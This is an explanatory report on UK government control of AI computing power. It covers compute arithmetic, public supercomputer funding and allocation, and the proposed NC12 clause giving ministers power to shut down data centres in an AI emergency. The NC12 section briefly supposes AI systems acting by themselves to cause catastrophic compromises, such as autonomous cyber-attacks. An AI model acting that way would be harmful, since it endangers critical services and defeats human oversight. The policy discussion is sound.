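# Government control of AI computing power: the UK proposals and the debate over public compute

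## What AI computing power is, and six ways a government can control it

Government control of AI computing power means using public money, law or ownership to decide who uses the chips and data centres behind AI systems, for what purpose, and whether those machines run at all. Private companies own most of these chips and data centres, but governments have paid for some capacity and given it to researchers, tried to keep some of it out of foreign hands, and banned the sale of certain chips abroad. In Britain, members of both Houses of Parliament have proposed giving a minister the power to switch off data centres. These powers are all called "control", which is confusing because a state can hold one without the others.

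The industry term for computing power is *compute*, which covers the chips and the buildings that house them as well as the calculations they perform. In *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Davies and Vipra (2025) divide compute into hardware (the chips), software (which manages the data and lets programmers use the chips) and infrastructure (servers, cabling, cooling).

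### Chips, clusters and data centres

Most large AI systems run on chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers designed them to draw video-game images, which takes many small sums that can be done at the same time. The main processor in an ordinary computer can do a wider range of work but is slower at this kind of bulk arithmetic. Neural networks, the technique behind most current AI, also rely on bulk arithmetic. Researchers began training them on GPUs around 2010 to 2012, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the present era of AI to that change.

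A server is a box with several chips in it. A cluster is a large number of servers joined by fast links so that they can work on one job as a single machine. A data centre is the building that houses them, with its power supply and cooling, and it may hold one cluster or several unrelated ones. Most customers rent computing time over the internet, which is called cloud computing.

GPUs working on the same model have to exchange results constantly, and distance slows this down, so operators usually keep a cluster in one place. The cluster is large, uses a lot of power and has a fixed location, which is a good part of why governments are interested in it. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to find, count and withhold than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy, and that a handful of firms dominate several steps in chipmaking.

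### Training and inference

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers. To train a language model, the developer splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and the training software then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This happens trillions of times. Inference happens after training. The parameters stay fixed, and the model answers a user's question one token at a time.

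The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one basic arithmetic operation such as a single multiplication. (With a capital S on the end, FLOPS means operations per second, the speed of a machine.) The usual estimate for a training run is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Do VSR Models Generalize Beyond LRS3?* (2023), a paper on lip-reading models, explains where the six comes from. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working backward, to find out how each parameter should change, takes about four more, for a total of about six.

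It is only an estimate. Mixture-of-experts models use a fraction of their parameters on any given token, and for those models *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training AI models, puts the true multiplier for language models typically between five and eight.

Among the models in *ÜberWeb* is one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which works out at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Now take a model 25 times as large, with 200 billion parameters, and train it on the same amount of text:

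6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose the developer has 5,000 GPUs, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. This assumed speed allows for the time chips spend waiting for data. Together the GPUs perform 2 × 10^18 operations a second, so the run takes 9 million seconds, which is 2,500 hours or about 104 days. Providers of shared compute generally measure use in GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour). Running 5,000 GPUs for 2,500 hours takes 12.5 million GPU-hours.

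The same run would take 87 days with a multiplier of five and 139 days with a multiplier of eight. The difference matters if a law sets a compute threshold, a figure in FLOP that triggers legal duties. If the threshold were 2 × 10^25 FLOP, this run could fall above or below it depending on how the developer did the calculation.

The formula also leaves out the extra computation used in reinforcement learning, which developers commonly do after the main training run. In this stage, the model writes many attempts at a task, and the training process strengthens whatever produced the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to write each token of those attempts, another to check it against a reference copy of the model, and then the usual computation for training on it. At two operations per parameter for each forward pass, the total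 is roughly ten operations per parameter per token, compared with six in the simple formula.

Inference takes little compute per answer, but the total can exceed that of training. An answer of 1,000 tokens from the 200-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10^14 operations, or one second's work for one of the GPUs above (leaving aside the tokens in the question). 45 billion such answers use as much compute as the whole training run, and a service with 100 million users, each asking for ten answers a day, would produce that many in 45 days. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that inference already accounted for the majority of AI compute, and cited an older estimate from Amazon's cloud business that it made up 90% of the workload there. Those figures are dated, and the balance may have shifted as reinforcement learning has grown. Still, a rule that applies only to training leaves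 out much of what data centres do.

### Six forms of control, and one data centre

As an example, the 5,000 GPUs might be in a single data centre in the north of England that an American cloud company owns and operates. Its customers include a university and a British developer that wants to train the 200-billion-parameter model. The British government, or any other, could make several kinds of decision about this data centre.

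A government could provide compute, which means paying for access and choosing who gets it. Suppose it buys a million GPU-hours, 8% of what the building can supply in those 104 days, and gives them to hospital researchers. It picks the researchers and can attach conditions to their use of the machines, but it has no say over the other 92%. Davies and Vipra define *public compute* by its government funding, and their examples range from state supercomputers to vouchers for commercial cloud services. A government can therefore be a large provider of compute without owning any chips, though Davies and Vipra warn that vouchers may simply subsidise the companies that already dominate the market.

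A government can also keep compute under national jurisdiction. This means deciding whose law and whose operational orders govern the machines, and whether they would keep working if a foreign supplier withdrew. Compute that meets that standard is *sovereign compute* in the strict sense, though Sastry and colleagues note that some people apply the word to anything located inside the country. The data centre in the example is in England and subject to English law, but the people who can lock users out or stop the software updates may work in another country, for a company that answers to another government. Sastry and colleagues list espionage, sabotage, price rises and political interference among the risks of relying on foreign-owned or foreign-located machines. To make this data centre sovereign, Britain would need an operator under its own authority, with the staff, spare parts and software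 to keep it running without foreign suppliers, though the government still would not be choosing the customers.

A government can have jurisdiction over a data centre without having the power to order the centre, or an AI system inside it, to shut down. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who wants Britain to have this power, told fellow members in June 2026 that most of the public would be surprised to learn that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). Even without a dedicated shutdown power, ministers may have other ways to intervene, now or in future. The cyber security bill that Sobel wants to amend contains a separate provision for ministerial directions, and Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records an argument over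 how much of those directions Parliament would get to see.

With a shutdown power, a minister could halt the developer's training run on day 60, but could not give the idle GPUs to the university or reduce British users' dependence on the American company. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* makes the point about dependence in its title. If the system is an open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download and run on their own hardware, switching off this data centre stops only the copies in it.

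Ownership gives a government the broadest control of the six, but no authority over privately owned data centres. If the British state bought the data centre, it could decide which chips to install, who operates them, what to charge and whom to turn away. It could give the hospital researchers computing time without having to buy it from anyone, and it could switch off its own machines without a new statute. Its compute might still not be sovereign. Nvidia's GPUs need Nvidia's own software, CUDA, as Davies and Vipra point out, so a state that owns every machine can still depend on a foreign company to keep them useful.

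Licensing controls an activity, whoever owns the hardware. Anyone who wants to carry it out must apply to the state and wait for permission. In the example, the British developer would need permission before starting the run, or the cloud company would need it before renting out so many GPUs at once. Sastry and colleagues describe proposals of both types, mainly for frontier models, the most capable at a given time. A compute threshold is an obvious way to decide who has to apply, but a rule with a threshold is not necessarily a licence. The American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models. Companies above it had to notify the government and share their safety test results, but they did not need permission. The run in the example would use less than a fifth of that many operations. A licensing authority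 can refuse a run altogether, which a government that only hands out GPU-hours cannot do, but it has no GPU-hours of its own to give.

An export control lets a state decide whether goods, software or technology may go to a particular country or user. That state may not be Britain, because if the GPUs come from an American supplier, US officials can decide whether they reach the north of England. Rules that the United States issued in October 2022 barred the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations. Britain could use an export control to forbid the cloud company to resell its old GPUs to buyers in certain countries, but this would give it no say in what the company uses them for before then.

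A control on shipments doesn't stop a customer abroad from renting chips remotely. A Chinese firm could train its model in the English data centre over the internet. Sastry and colleagues describe this as a potential loophole in the 2022 rules and report proposals to make cloud companies check who their large customers are.

Several governments can have some control over the same building at once. The US government may have approved the chips, and the UK government may be paying for a twelfth of the computing hours, while an American company may still make almost all the day-to-day decisions.

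### The two UK initiatives

The UK proposals are a public computing programme and a separate attempt to give ministers emergency power over data centres. The UK Government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030. This includes a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the country's publicly funded group of AI supercomputers, through dedicated machines, rented cloud capacity and partnerships with companies. The emergency power concerns the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require data centres to take security measures and report serious incidents (Gowling WLG, *Regulating data centres*). In 2026, parliamentarians tried to add a "last-resort power" to the bill. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would let ministers direct a shutdown in an AI emergency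 that poses a catastrophic risk, with recourse to the High Court, and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones put forward a version in the Lords. Neither initiative gives the state general control of private compute, because the AIRR programme allocates capacity that the government has paid for and the last-resort power would apply only in an emergency.

The government opposes the shutdown power. In September, the Cabinet Office responded that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). In October, the government tabled its own clause, which Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises as a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and require tests of their models. The Bill is not yet law and is due to return to the Lords on 7 December 2026 (Business Quarter, 2026, *Cyber notification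 rules raise communications challenges*).

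## The UK programme to build and share out public compute

Three governments have run Britain's public compute programme since 2023, with one cancellation, three published plans and a change of department.

The programme began with the Future of Compute review, an independent report to ministers in March 2023. The reviewers found a serious shortage of publicly owned computing. They recommended an exascale supercomputer, which performs at least 10^18 high-precision operations a second, and separate machines designed for AI. In its briefing *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the technology industry's trade body, techUK, credits the review with the creation of the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The then Conservative government put AIRR's first two supercomputers in Bristol (Isambard-AI) and Cambridge (Dawn), and promised an exascale machine for Edinburgh.

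Labour took office in July 2024 and the next month shelved £1.3 billion of planned spending, £800 million of it for the Edinburgh machine and £500 million for expanding AIRR. It kept Isambard-AI and Dawn. Ministers said their predecessors had announced the money without budgeting for it. Labour and the Conservatives argued about this for a long time, as Salmon (2026) recalls in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*.

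Keir Starmer's government reversed the policy five months later, when it adopted a 50-point plan that the entrepreneur Matt Clifford had written for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The promise to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030 comes from this plan, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). The Compute Roadmap followed in July 2025 with a budget. In April 2026 the government launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund that invests in British AI companies and can also give them time on AIRR. The government's launch announcement, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, describes the fund as a "bet" on British founders. A plan for AI chips followed in June. Andy Burnham became prime minister later that year, and DSIT's work on compute passed to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

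### Two supercomputers at £750 million each

The UK Government's Roadmap provides for up to £2 billion in spending. More than £1 billion of this is for AIRR, whose capacity should grow from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS", and up to £750 million is for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. That leaves at most £250 million for everything else, including software and training.

One exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second. "AI" means that the operations use low-precision numbers, which are precise enough for neural networks but not for many scientific simulations. A machine therefore scores much higher in AI exaFLOPS than it does on traditional scientific work, so the 420 figure can't be compared directly with the speed of the exascale machine that the 2023 reviewers wanted.

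Edinburgh's £750 million is slightly less than the £800 million that Labour shelved, and not all of it adds capacity, because the new machine replaces ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer. When the Roadmap came out, most of Britain's public research systems had at most 18 months of working life left, so a good part of the programme's early spending maintains existing capacity.

The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) then announced another £750 million supercomputer, separate from the one in Edinburgh. The Edinburgh machine is a general scientific computer for modelling and simulation as well as AI, and is due to open in early 2027. The Hardware Plan's machine is part of AIRR. It will be "heterogeneous", meaning that it combines several kinds of chip, including new designs from young companies and, eventually, quantum processors.

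The machine in the Hardware Plan is new, but the £750 million for it is probably money the government had announced eleven months earlier in the Roadmap. A timetable at the end of the Roadmap listed about £750 million for further AIRR expansion from 2027, on top of Edinburgh's share. The amount, programme and period all match, and in the Hardware Plan ministers refer back to the £1 billion they had promised AIRR.

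That matters for the Hardware Plan's headline figure of "over £1.1 billion". The items behind it are:

- £750 million for the supercomputer
- £120 million for developing and testing AI hardware
- up to £150 million for a venture capital fund
- £80 million for skills
- £18 million for research on hardware security

These add up to £1,118 million. Without the supercomputer, the total is £368 million. At most that much can be new since the Roadmap, and some of it expands existing schemes. Ministers describe the £1.1 billion as public and private investment, though every item looks like public money. The £500 million for Sovereign AI is separate, and the government had announced that in 2025 too.

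The government has set aside £400 million for specialised chips that few researchers have used, which is more than half of the £750 million cost of AIRR's biggest machine. Of the £400 million, £150 million (up from an earlier £100 million) is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product before it is ready so that its maker can show investors it has a customer. The other £250 million is for further specialised hardware.

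Ministers had meant to award the advance commitment in the summer of 2026 but announced it on 6 December. Three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, will share contracts worth £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Fractile designs chips for inference and Lumai makes processors that calculate with light. The state is also a shareholder in Fractile and OLIX through Sovereign AI's investments.

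AIRR now has to promote a British chip industry as well as serve researchers, and those aims can conflict. Davies and Vipra's point about Nvidia's CUDA software applies here, since code written for Nvidia's chips may need a lot of work before it runs on anything else. If one of the three companies delivers late, researchers lose computing time that an ordinary order of GPUs would have given them. But buying only Nvidia chips would deepen Britain's dependence on one foreign supplier, and a cheaper specialised chip is most plausible for running finished models. Risking £150 million on this seems reasonable, but £400 million is a big gamble when the whole expansion has a little over £1 billion.

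The Burnham government has kept nearly all of this. In the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026), published on 8 December, ministers recommit to the Hardware Plan and the £750 million machine. They add £9.8 million for an "AIRR Foundry" at Durham University, a smaller supercomputer where British companies can demonstrate their hardware to customers, and raise the budget for expanding a chip-testing laboratory from £20 million to £25 million. Ministers now emphasise reindustrialisation, talking more about jobs and British manufacturing and less about science. The word "delivered" in the title overstates progress, because almost half of the £300 million is the chip contracts from two days earlier.

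### Who gets time on AIRR, and who decides

For years, the managers of Britain's public supercomputers mainly tried to keep the machines busy. In the Roadmap, ministers criticise this approach and say they would rather choose the most important work. Under one of their principles, "Inclusivity, but not equality", anyone may apply, but AIRR will not spread its capacity thinly. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the general conditions are that a project takes place in Britain and aims to benefit the country.

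Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* sets out the three routes to public compute that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, runs for general applicants. Start-ups can go to Sovereign AI, which gives its terms in *Offer Beyond Investment*. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models for dangers, has its own share.

| Route | Who it is for | Size of grant | Who chooses |
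|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, industry and elsewhere, including beginners | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | UKRI |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK companies | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | UKRI |
| AI Open Access | UK researchers and developers in the government's priority areas | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months | Other applicants score; UKRI and BIST decide |
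| Sovereign AI | UK start-ups | Up to 1 million GPU-hours | Sovereign AI |
| AI Security Institute | The institute's own work | No published figure | The institute |

The Open Access route has the most elaborate procedure, and the UK government's *AI open access call* explains how its 2026 round worked. Applicants had until 17 July to submit a proposal in one of six areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research or quantum technology. UKRI first checked that each proposal was eligible. Each applicant then scored up to five rival proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline automatically lost their own application. To stop applicants marking down competitors, the organisers used separate pools so that nobody's scores could affect the ranking of their own bid.

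The scores put each application in one of three tiers. The top tier got computing time first, with a partial lottery if there was not enough for everyone in it. The middle tier then entered a partial lottery for whatever remained, and the bottom tier got nothing. Officials from UKRI and BIST made the final decision.

This was a change from the previous autumn. For the first of the large research calls, the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) promised that independent panels of scientists and computing experts would assess applications for grants of 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours. Asking applicants to review each other is faster and spreads the work, and choosing by lottery acknowledges how little separates the proposals in the middle of the ranking. But an applicant is less independent than a panellist and may know much less about the subject.

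AIRR, which ministers often describe as free, is free for universities, but British subsidy law limits what a company can receive. The open access rules cap the awarded compute at a share of the project's total cost, and the company has to fund the rest. For experimental development, the category closest to making a product, the cap is 45% for a small company and 35% for a medium-sized one. For feasibility studies and industrial research, the caps are 70% and 60%. If a small company wins 100,000 GPU-hours for experimental development and the going rate is £2 an hour, the compute is worth £200,000. The project must then cost at least £444,000, and the company has to fund the other £244,000, which covers staff and other eligible expenses.

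In the Roadmap, the government guaranteed the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit a dedicated track each and left them to allocate the time. The institute uses its capacity to evaluate models and probe them for weaknesses. The Sovereign AI Unit passes its share on to companies, which it assesses on strategic relevance to Britain, growth prospects, technical quality and need for compute. The weakness of the guarantee is that the Roadmap gives no number of GPU-hours, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the machine is reserved before the open competitions begin.

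Ministers have a good deal of influence over who gets the machines, though they do not assess applications themselves. They choose the priority areas, their department shares the final decision with UKRI, and the two bodies with guaranteed time both belong to the government. The open access rules also let UKRI and BIST pause anyone's access for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", with as much notice as they can give. In the Roadmap, ministers give public health threats and security as examples. In a crisis, the government can therefore reassign its own supercomputers to whomever it chooses without a new law, whereas it has to persuade or pay the owner of a private data centre to do the same.

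### What a million GPU-hours buys

The largest grant that Sovereign AI offers a start-up is 1 million GPU-hours. On a machine with 5,000 GPUs, that is

1,000,000 GPU-hours ÷ 5,000 GPUs = 200 hours

or a little over eight days of the whole machine. Isambard-AI has 5,444 GPUs, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), so there it would be about seven and a half days. No start-up gets the whole machine for a week, of course. Spread over a year, the grant is equivalent to having 114 GPUs running day and night.

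That is a lot for a young company. At the chip speed assumed earlier (4 × 10^14 useful operations a second), a million GPU-hours is about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for two training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. But it is 8% of the compute needed for the earlier example's 200-billion-parameter run, and leading companies train on a far larger scale than that. A start-up can use AIRR to build a good specialised model or to test an idea before taking it to investors, but not to compete with the largest AI companies on scale.

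Isambard-AI could supply a theoretical maximum of about 48 million GPU-hours a year if every chip ran constantly. The 2026 Open Access round had a budget of up to 8 million, a sixth of that maximum. This was enough for five projects at the largest permitted request of 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 160 at the smallest of 50,000. The "big bets" that ministers favour in the Roadmap therefore use compute that could support many smaller projects.

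### Capacity and demand so far

An infographic published with the UK government's one-year progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), puts national AI compute at 2 exaFLOPS in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from Isambard-AI, which opened in July 2025. In the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, its director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, says that 8 billion people each doing one calculation a second would need 80 years to match one second of the machine's work. That is about 2 × 10^19 calculations a second, or 20 exaFLOPS, which leaves roughly one of the 21 for Dawn.

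In January 2026 the government promised to increase "supercomputing capacity" sixfold, according to the summary that came with DSIT's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance among plans* (2026). The increase applied only to Cambridge, as the progress report itself, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), makes clear, so it is a smaller step towards the twentyfold target than the summary suggests. If Dawn provides about one exaFLOPS, a sixfold increase takes Cambridge to about six and the country to about 26. Cambridge now has a second machine, Zenith, and applicants to the Gateway route can get time on it, as UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* shows. On this rough estimate, Britain has 6% of the capacity it wants by 2030.

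It would be unfair to call the programme late on that basis, because the government always meant to spend most of the money towards the end, with annual investment passing £300 million in 2029. Price is the harder problem. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, or about £11 million per exaFLOPS. To add another 400 exaFLOPS for around £1 billion, the government would have to pay about £2.5 million per exaFLOPS. Chips do get cheaper for a given amount of arithmetic, and a quarter of the 2025 price by 2029 is plausible, especially if officials count operations on even shorter numbers. But the budget also has to cover the £750 million supercomputer and up to £250 million of rented cloud capacity, which is available only until the contract ends. Together, these would use roughly all of the £1 billion.

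Isambard-AI and Dawn have slipped down the ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers as other countries build their own. Salmon notes that Isambard-AI fell from eleventh in November 2025 to fifteenth a year later, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. The ranking is based on high-precision arithmetic, so it understates how good the machines are at AI, but they would have fallen on any measure.

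The existing machines are heavily used. In its first year Isambard-AI served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, on subjects including dementia and dairy farming, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026). "Demand was pent up," McIntosh-Smith told the university. London Economics, a consultancy that evaluated AIRR's first phase for the government, called the speed of its construction "remarkable". Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. About two-fifths of all users told the evaluators that AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services.

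Salmon, who reports these findings, also gives the consultants' central estimate that public compute spending returns £6 for every £1. The estimate depends heavily on forecasts, because the machines have not been running long enough for most of the benefits to appear. The users who reported new products had received their computing time from the government, which gave them a reason to speak well of the programme. It is also unclear from their answers how much of the work they would have done anyway on rented machines.

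The evidence of excess demand is stronger. London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity for most of the period it studied, but that capacity was starting to constrain demand by the end, largely because Sovereign AI had begun giving start-ups computing time. In three months, the fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Those requests, from start-ups alone, equal about 17 months of Isambard-AI's theoretical output. People ask for more when they don't have to pay, so 67 million overstates what the companies would buy. Still, the average request was about 335,000 GPU-hours, a third of the maximum, so most applicants did not ask for as much as they could get.

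The fund responded by doubling the compute set aside for its start-ups, though the Sovereign AI announcement gives no figure for the amount before or after. In June, the government also promised computing time to developers of open-source AI, as Saran (2026) reports in *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*. Until new machines arrive, any computing time promised to these groups reduces the amount available to other users.

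A government-commissioned forecast by the consultancy Technopolis is much harder to believe. It put current British demand at 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, measured in Nvidia H100 chips, and predicted 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of current demand. Salmon reports all three figures, but they are inconsistent. To meet 15% of even the lower estimate of current demand, national facilities would have to supply about 5 billion GPU-hours a year, over a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply.

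The estimates also imply an implausible amount of electricity use. Using 33 billion GPU-hours in a year means running 3.8 million H100s continuously. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 2.6 gigawatts. The government's forecast in the Roadmap implies that Britain had only about 2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025, most of it unsuited to AI. The 2031 figure would need some 88 gigawatts, well above Britain's peak electricity demand. Perhaps Technopolis counted work that British users send to data centres abroad, or estimated how much computing people want rather than how much they use. The 15% may come mainly from its survey, which Technopolis says probably over-represents people who already use national facilities. The survey is better evidence about who depends on AIRR. Academics do just under a third of their computing on national machines, while companies rely heavily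 on commercial cloud services.

### Growth Zones and the price of electricity

Ministers acknowledge in the Roadmap that public machines will only ever be a small share of Britain's compute. They are relying for the rest on private companies and on AI Growth Zones, where the government helps developers of large data centres get planning permission and a grid connection. They want Britain to have at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable capacity by 2030, three times its data-centre capacity in 2025. They want at least 500 megawatts in each main zone and more than a gigawatt in one.

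By January 2026 there were five zones: Oxfordshire, South Wales, North Wales, the North East of England, and Lanarkshire in Scotland. If each reaches 500 megawatts, they will total 2.5 gigawatts, so the government needs either much larger zones or a lot of building elsewhere.

The UK government credits the five zones with "generating £28.2 billion in investment, creating more than 15,000 jobs". Most of this must still be promises, because the same progress report lists "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" among the things still to do. The report does not separate temporary construction work from permanent jobs, and a finished data centre needs few staff for its size. Even at face value, the investment comes to almost £1.9 million per job, compared with about £330,000 for each of the 450 jobs that ministers expect from the chip contracts. Data centres are an expensive way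 to create jobs, though they may be worth having for other reasons.

Ministers also use several totals for private investment. The Roadmap gives £44 billion for AI data centres in the year to July 2025. The UK government infographic gives £68 billion "pledged" since January 2025. The £28.2 billion covers only the Growth Zones. The three totals overlap, so adding them together would count some investment twice, and none of them can be treated as money already spent.

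Electricity is the main obstacle. Industrial users in Britain pay more for it than in most rich countries, and data centres run day and night. The government has offered energy discounts to zones in Scotland and the North East, where wind farms often produce more power than the grid can carry south. It also points to small nuclear reactors in North Wales, but nobody expects them to generate power until well into the 2030s, too late for the target of 6 gigawatts by 2030. OpenAI has paused a planned data centre in Britain. Even so, ministers have refused a moratorium on new data centres. A moratorium would have made that target very hard to reach.

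Loughborough University's *Scaling AI Computing and Infrastructure within Net Zero Goals* points out that the public programme adds to demand for power while Britain is also trying to electrify heating and transport. But the programme needs little power compared with the planned private data centres, which are the real subject of the dispute over electricity. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts. Twenty machines like it would draw 100 megawatts, less than 2% of the 6 gigawatts planned, and newer chips should do the same work with less power.

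City AM's *'Ambition and delivery are not aligned'* (2026) made a similar complaint about the Action Plan as a whole after its first year. It said Britain's leading AI firms had raised over £20 billion in private money, but the infrastructure might not be keeping up. The UK government counted 38 of the plan's 50 actions as met by then. These assessments can both be true, because designating a zone or opening a competition completes an action long before anyone can run a model on the resulting infrastructure.

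Much of the new private capacity will stand on sites that the state has helped with planning, power and discounts. The Roadmap does not require companies to provide computing time in return, though that would be a natural request, and a university next to a Growth Zone has no claim on the GPUs inside it. Ministers do propose partnerships in which private companies would design, build and perhaps operate new AIRR machines while the public keeps its access, and they plan to rent cloud capacity for AIRR users. The government would pay for the capacity in both cases.

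## The proposed UK power to shut down data centres

Ministers can reassign AIRR's supercomputers in a crisis because the government pays for them, but they have no equivalent power over the private data centres that hold most of Britain's compute. Alex Sobel's new clause, NC12, would let a minister order the shutdown of one of those data centres or of an AI system running in it.

Sobel wants to add NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018. These set cyber security rules for essential services such as energy, water, transport and health. The Bill extends them to large data centres and gives Ofcom, the communications regulator, a clearer role. Operators would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network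 and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan explains that the government uses a data centre's capacity as a rough guide to its importance. Some of the Bill's rules could still apply to a smaller data centre if it supplied an essential service.

### What a minister could order

NC12's shutdown power would take effect only once ministers had made regulations under the new law. Under the wording in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), regulations "may" give last-resort powers to the Secretary of State, the minister in charge of a government department. Ministers could therefore choose not to make any. They would still have to report to Parliament every six months on what might cause an AI emergency, including autonomous cyber-attacks and "superintelligent AI".

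Once the regulations existed, the minister could order a shutdown during an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- There is a security or operational compromise to one or more of the computer systems that the Bill covers.
- An AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre has caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether the system acted by itself or a person was directing it.
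- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

The Bill's definition of a compromise, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), is very broad. It includes both unauthorised access to a system and anything that enables it. The third condition is therefore the main one that excludes ordinary incidents. A catastrophic risk is one with "a reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, a significant loss of national security capability, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

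In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who supports NC12, told the Commons that "catastrophic" was the most serious level in the national risk register, the government's list of major threats. But NC12 doesn't mention the register, and its own definition looks less demanding, because a bad ransomware attack on the health service could plausibly count as large-scale disruption of an essential service.

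In another respect the definition is narrower than some supporters think. Andrea Miotti runs Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation and backs the clause. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, he said the clause would also help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. That is doubtful, because NC12 treats an AI system as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to providers and operators of essential services. A model still in training is normally available to neither. The power would therefore not cover the British developer's training run in the earlier example unless another system already in use caused an emergency in the same building.

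The duties on operators would apply all the time and cover data centres used for training. Operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide a secure channel for the minister's orders and run regular emergency exercises. Failing to do so would be an offence. NC12 doesn't expressly make it an offence to ignore the shutdown order, though the regulations could add that. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was breaking the rules or might be about to, the minister or a designated person could close the premises, turn systems off or take any other action necessary to control the risk.

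Operators would have a more limited route to the High Court than supporters have suggested. Under the proposed text, they could apply to the court only over the use of enforcement powers (closing premises and turning systems off), and the minister would give notice only after acting. The court could then confirm, vary or cancel the requirements, add new ones or order compensation. By contrast, Ward said that any operator who received a direction would have an immediate right to a High Court review, and Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible so that they could challenge the decision.

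An operator that obeyed a shutdown order at once would have no such right and would have to seek ordinary judicial review, where compensation is rare. As drafted, the clause gives more protection to an operator that refuses than to one that cooperates, which is presumably a mistake.

Before a data centre could resume operations, the operator would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. NC12 sets no deadline for these steps and doesn't say who approves the restart. Customers uninvolved in the emergency would also have to wait. Parliament would get a report on the order and the reasons for it within seven days, and the minister would have to try to arrange a debate in each House.

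### The Commons, the Lords and the drafting

Eleven MPs added their names to Sobel's clause: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. They included John McDonnell and Dawn Butler on the Labour left, and George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister. The government did not endorse the clause.

The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June 2026, along with many other amendments. Ward and another Labour MP, Luke Myer, spoke for it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records three votes that day, all on other amendments. The government won each by between 84 and 178 votes, and the Bill then passed its third reading without a vote. MPs have therefore never voted on the shutdown power, though given those margins it would almost certainly have lost.

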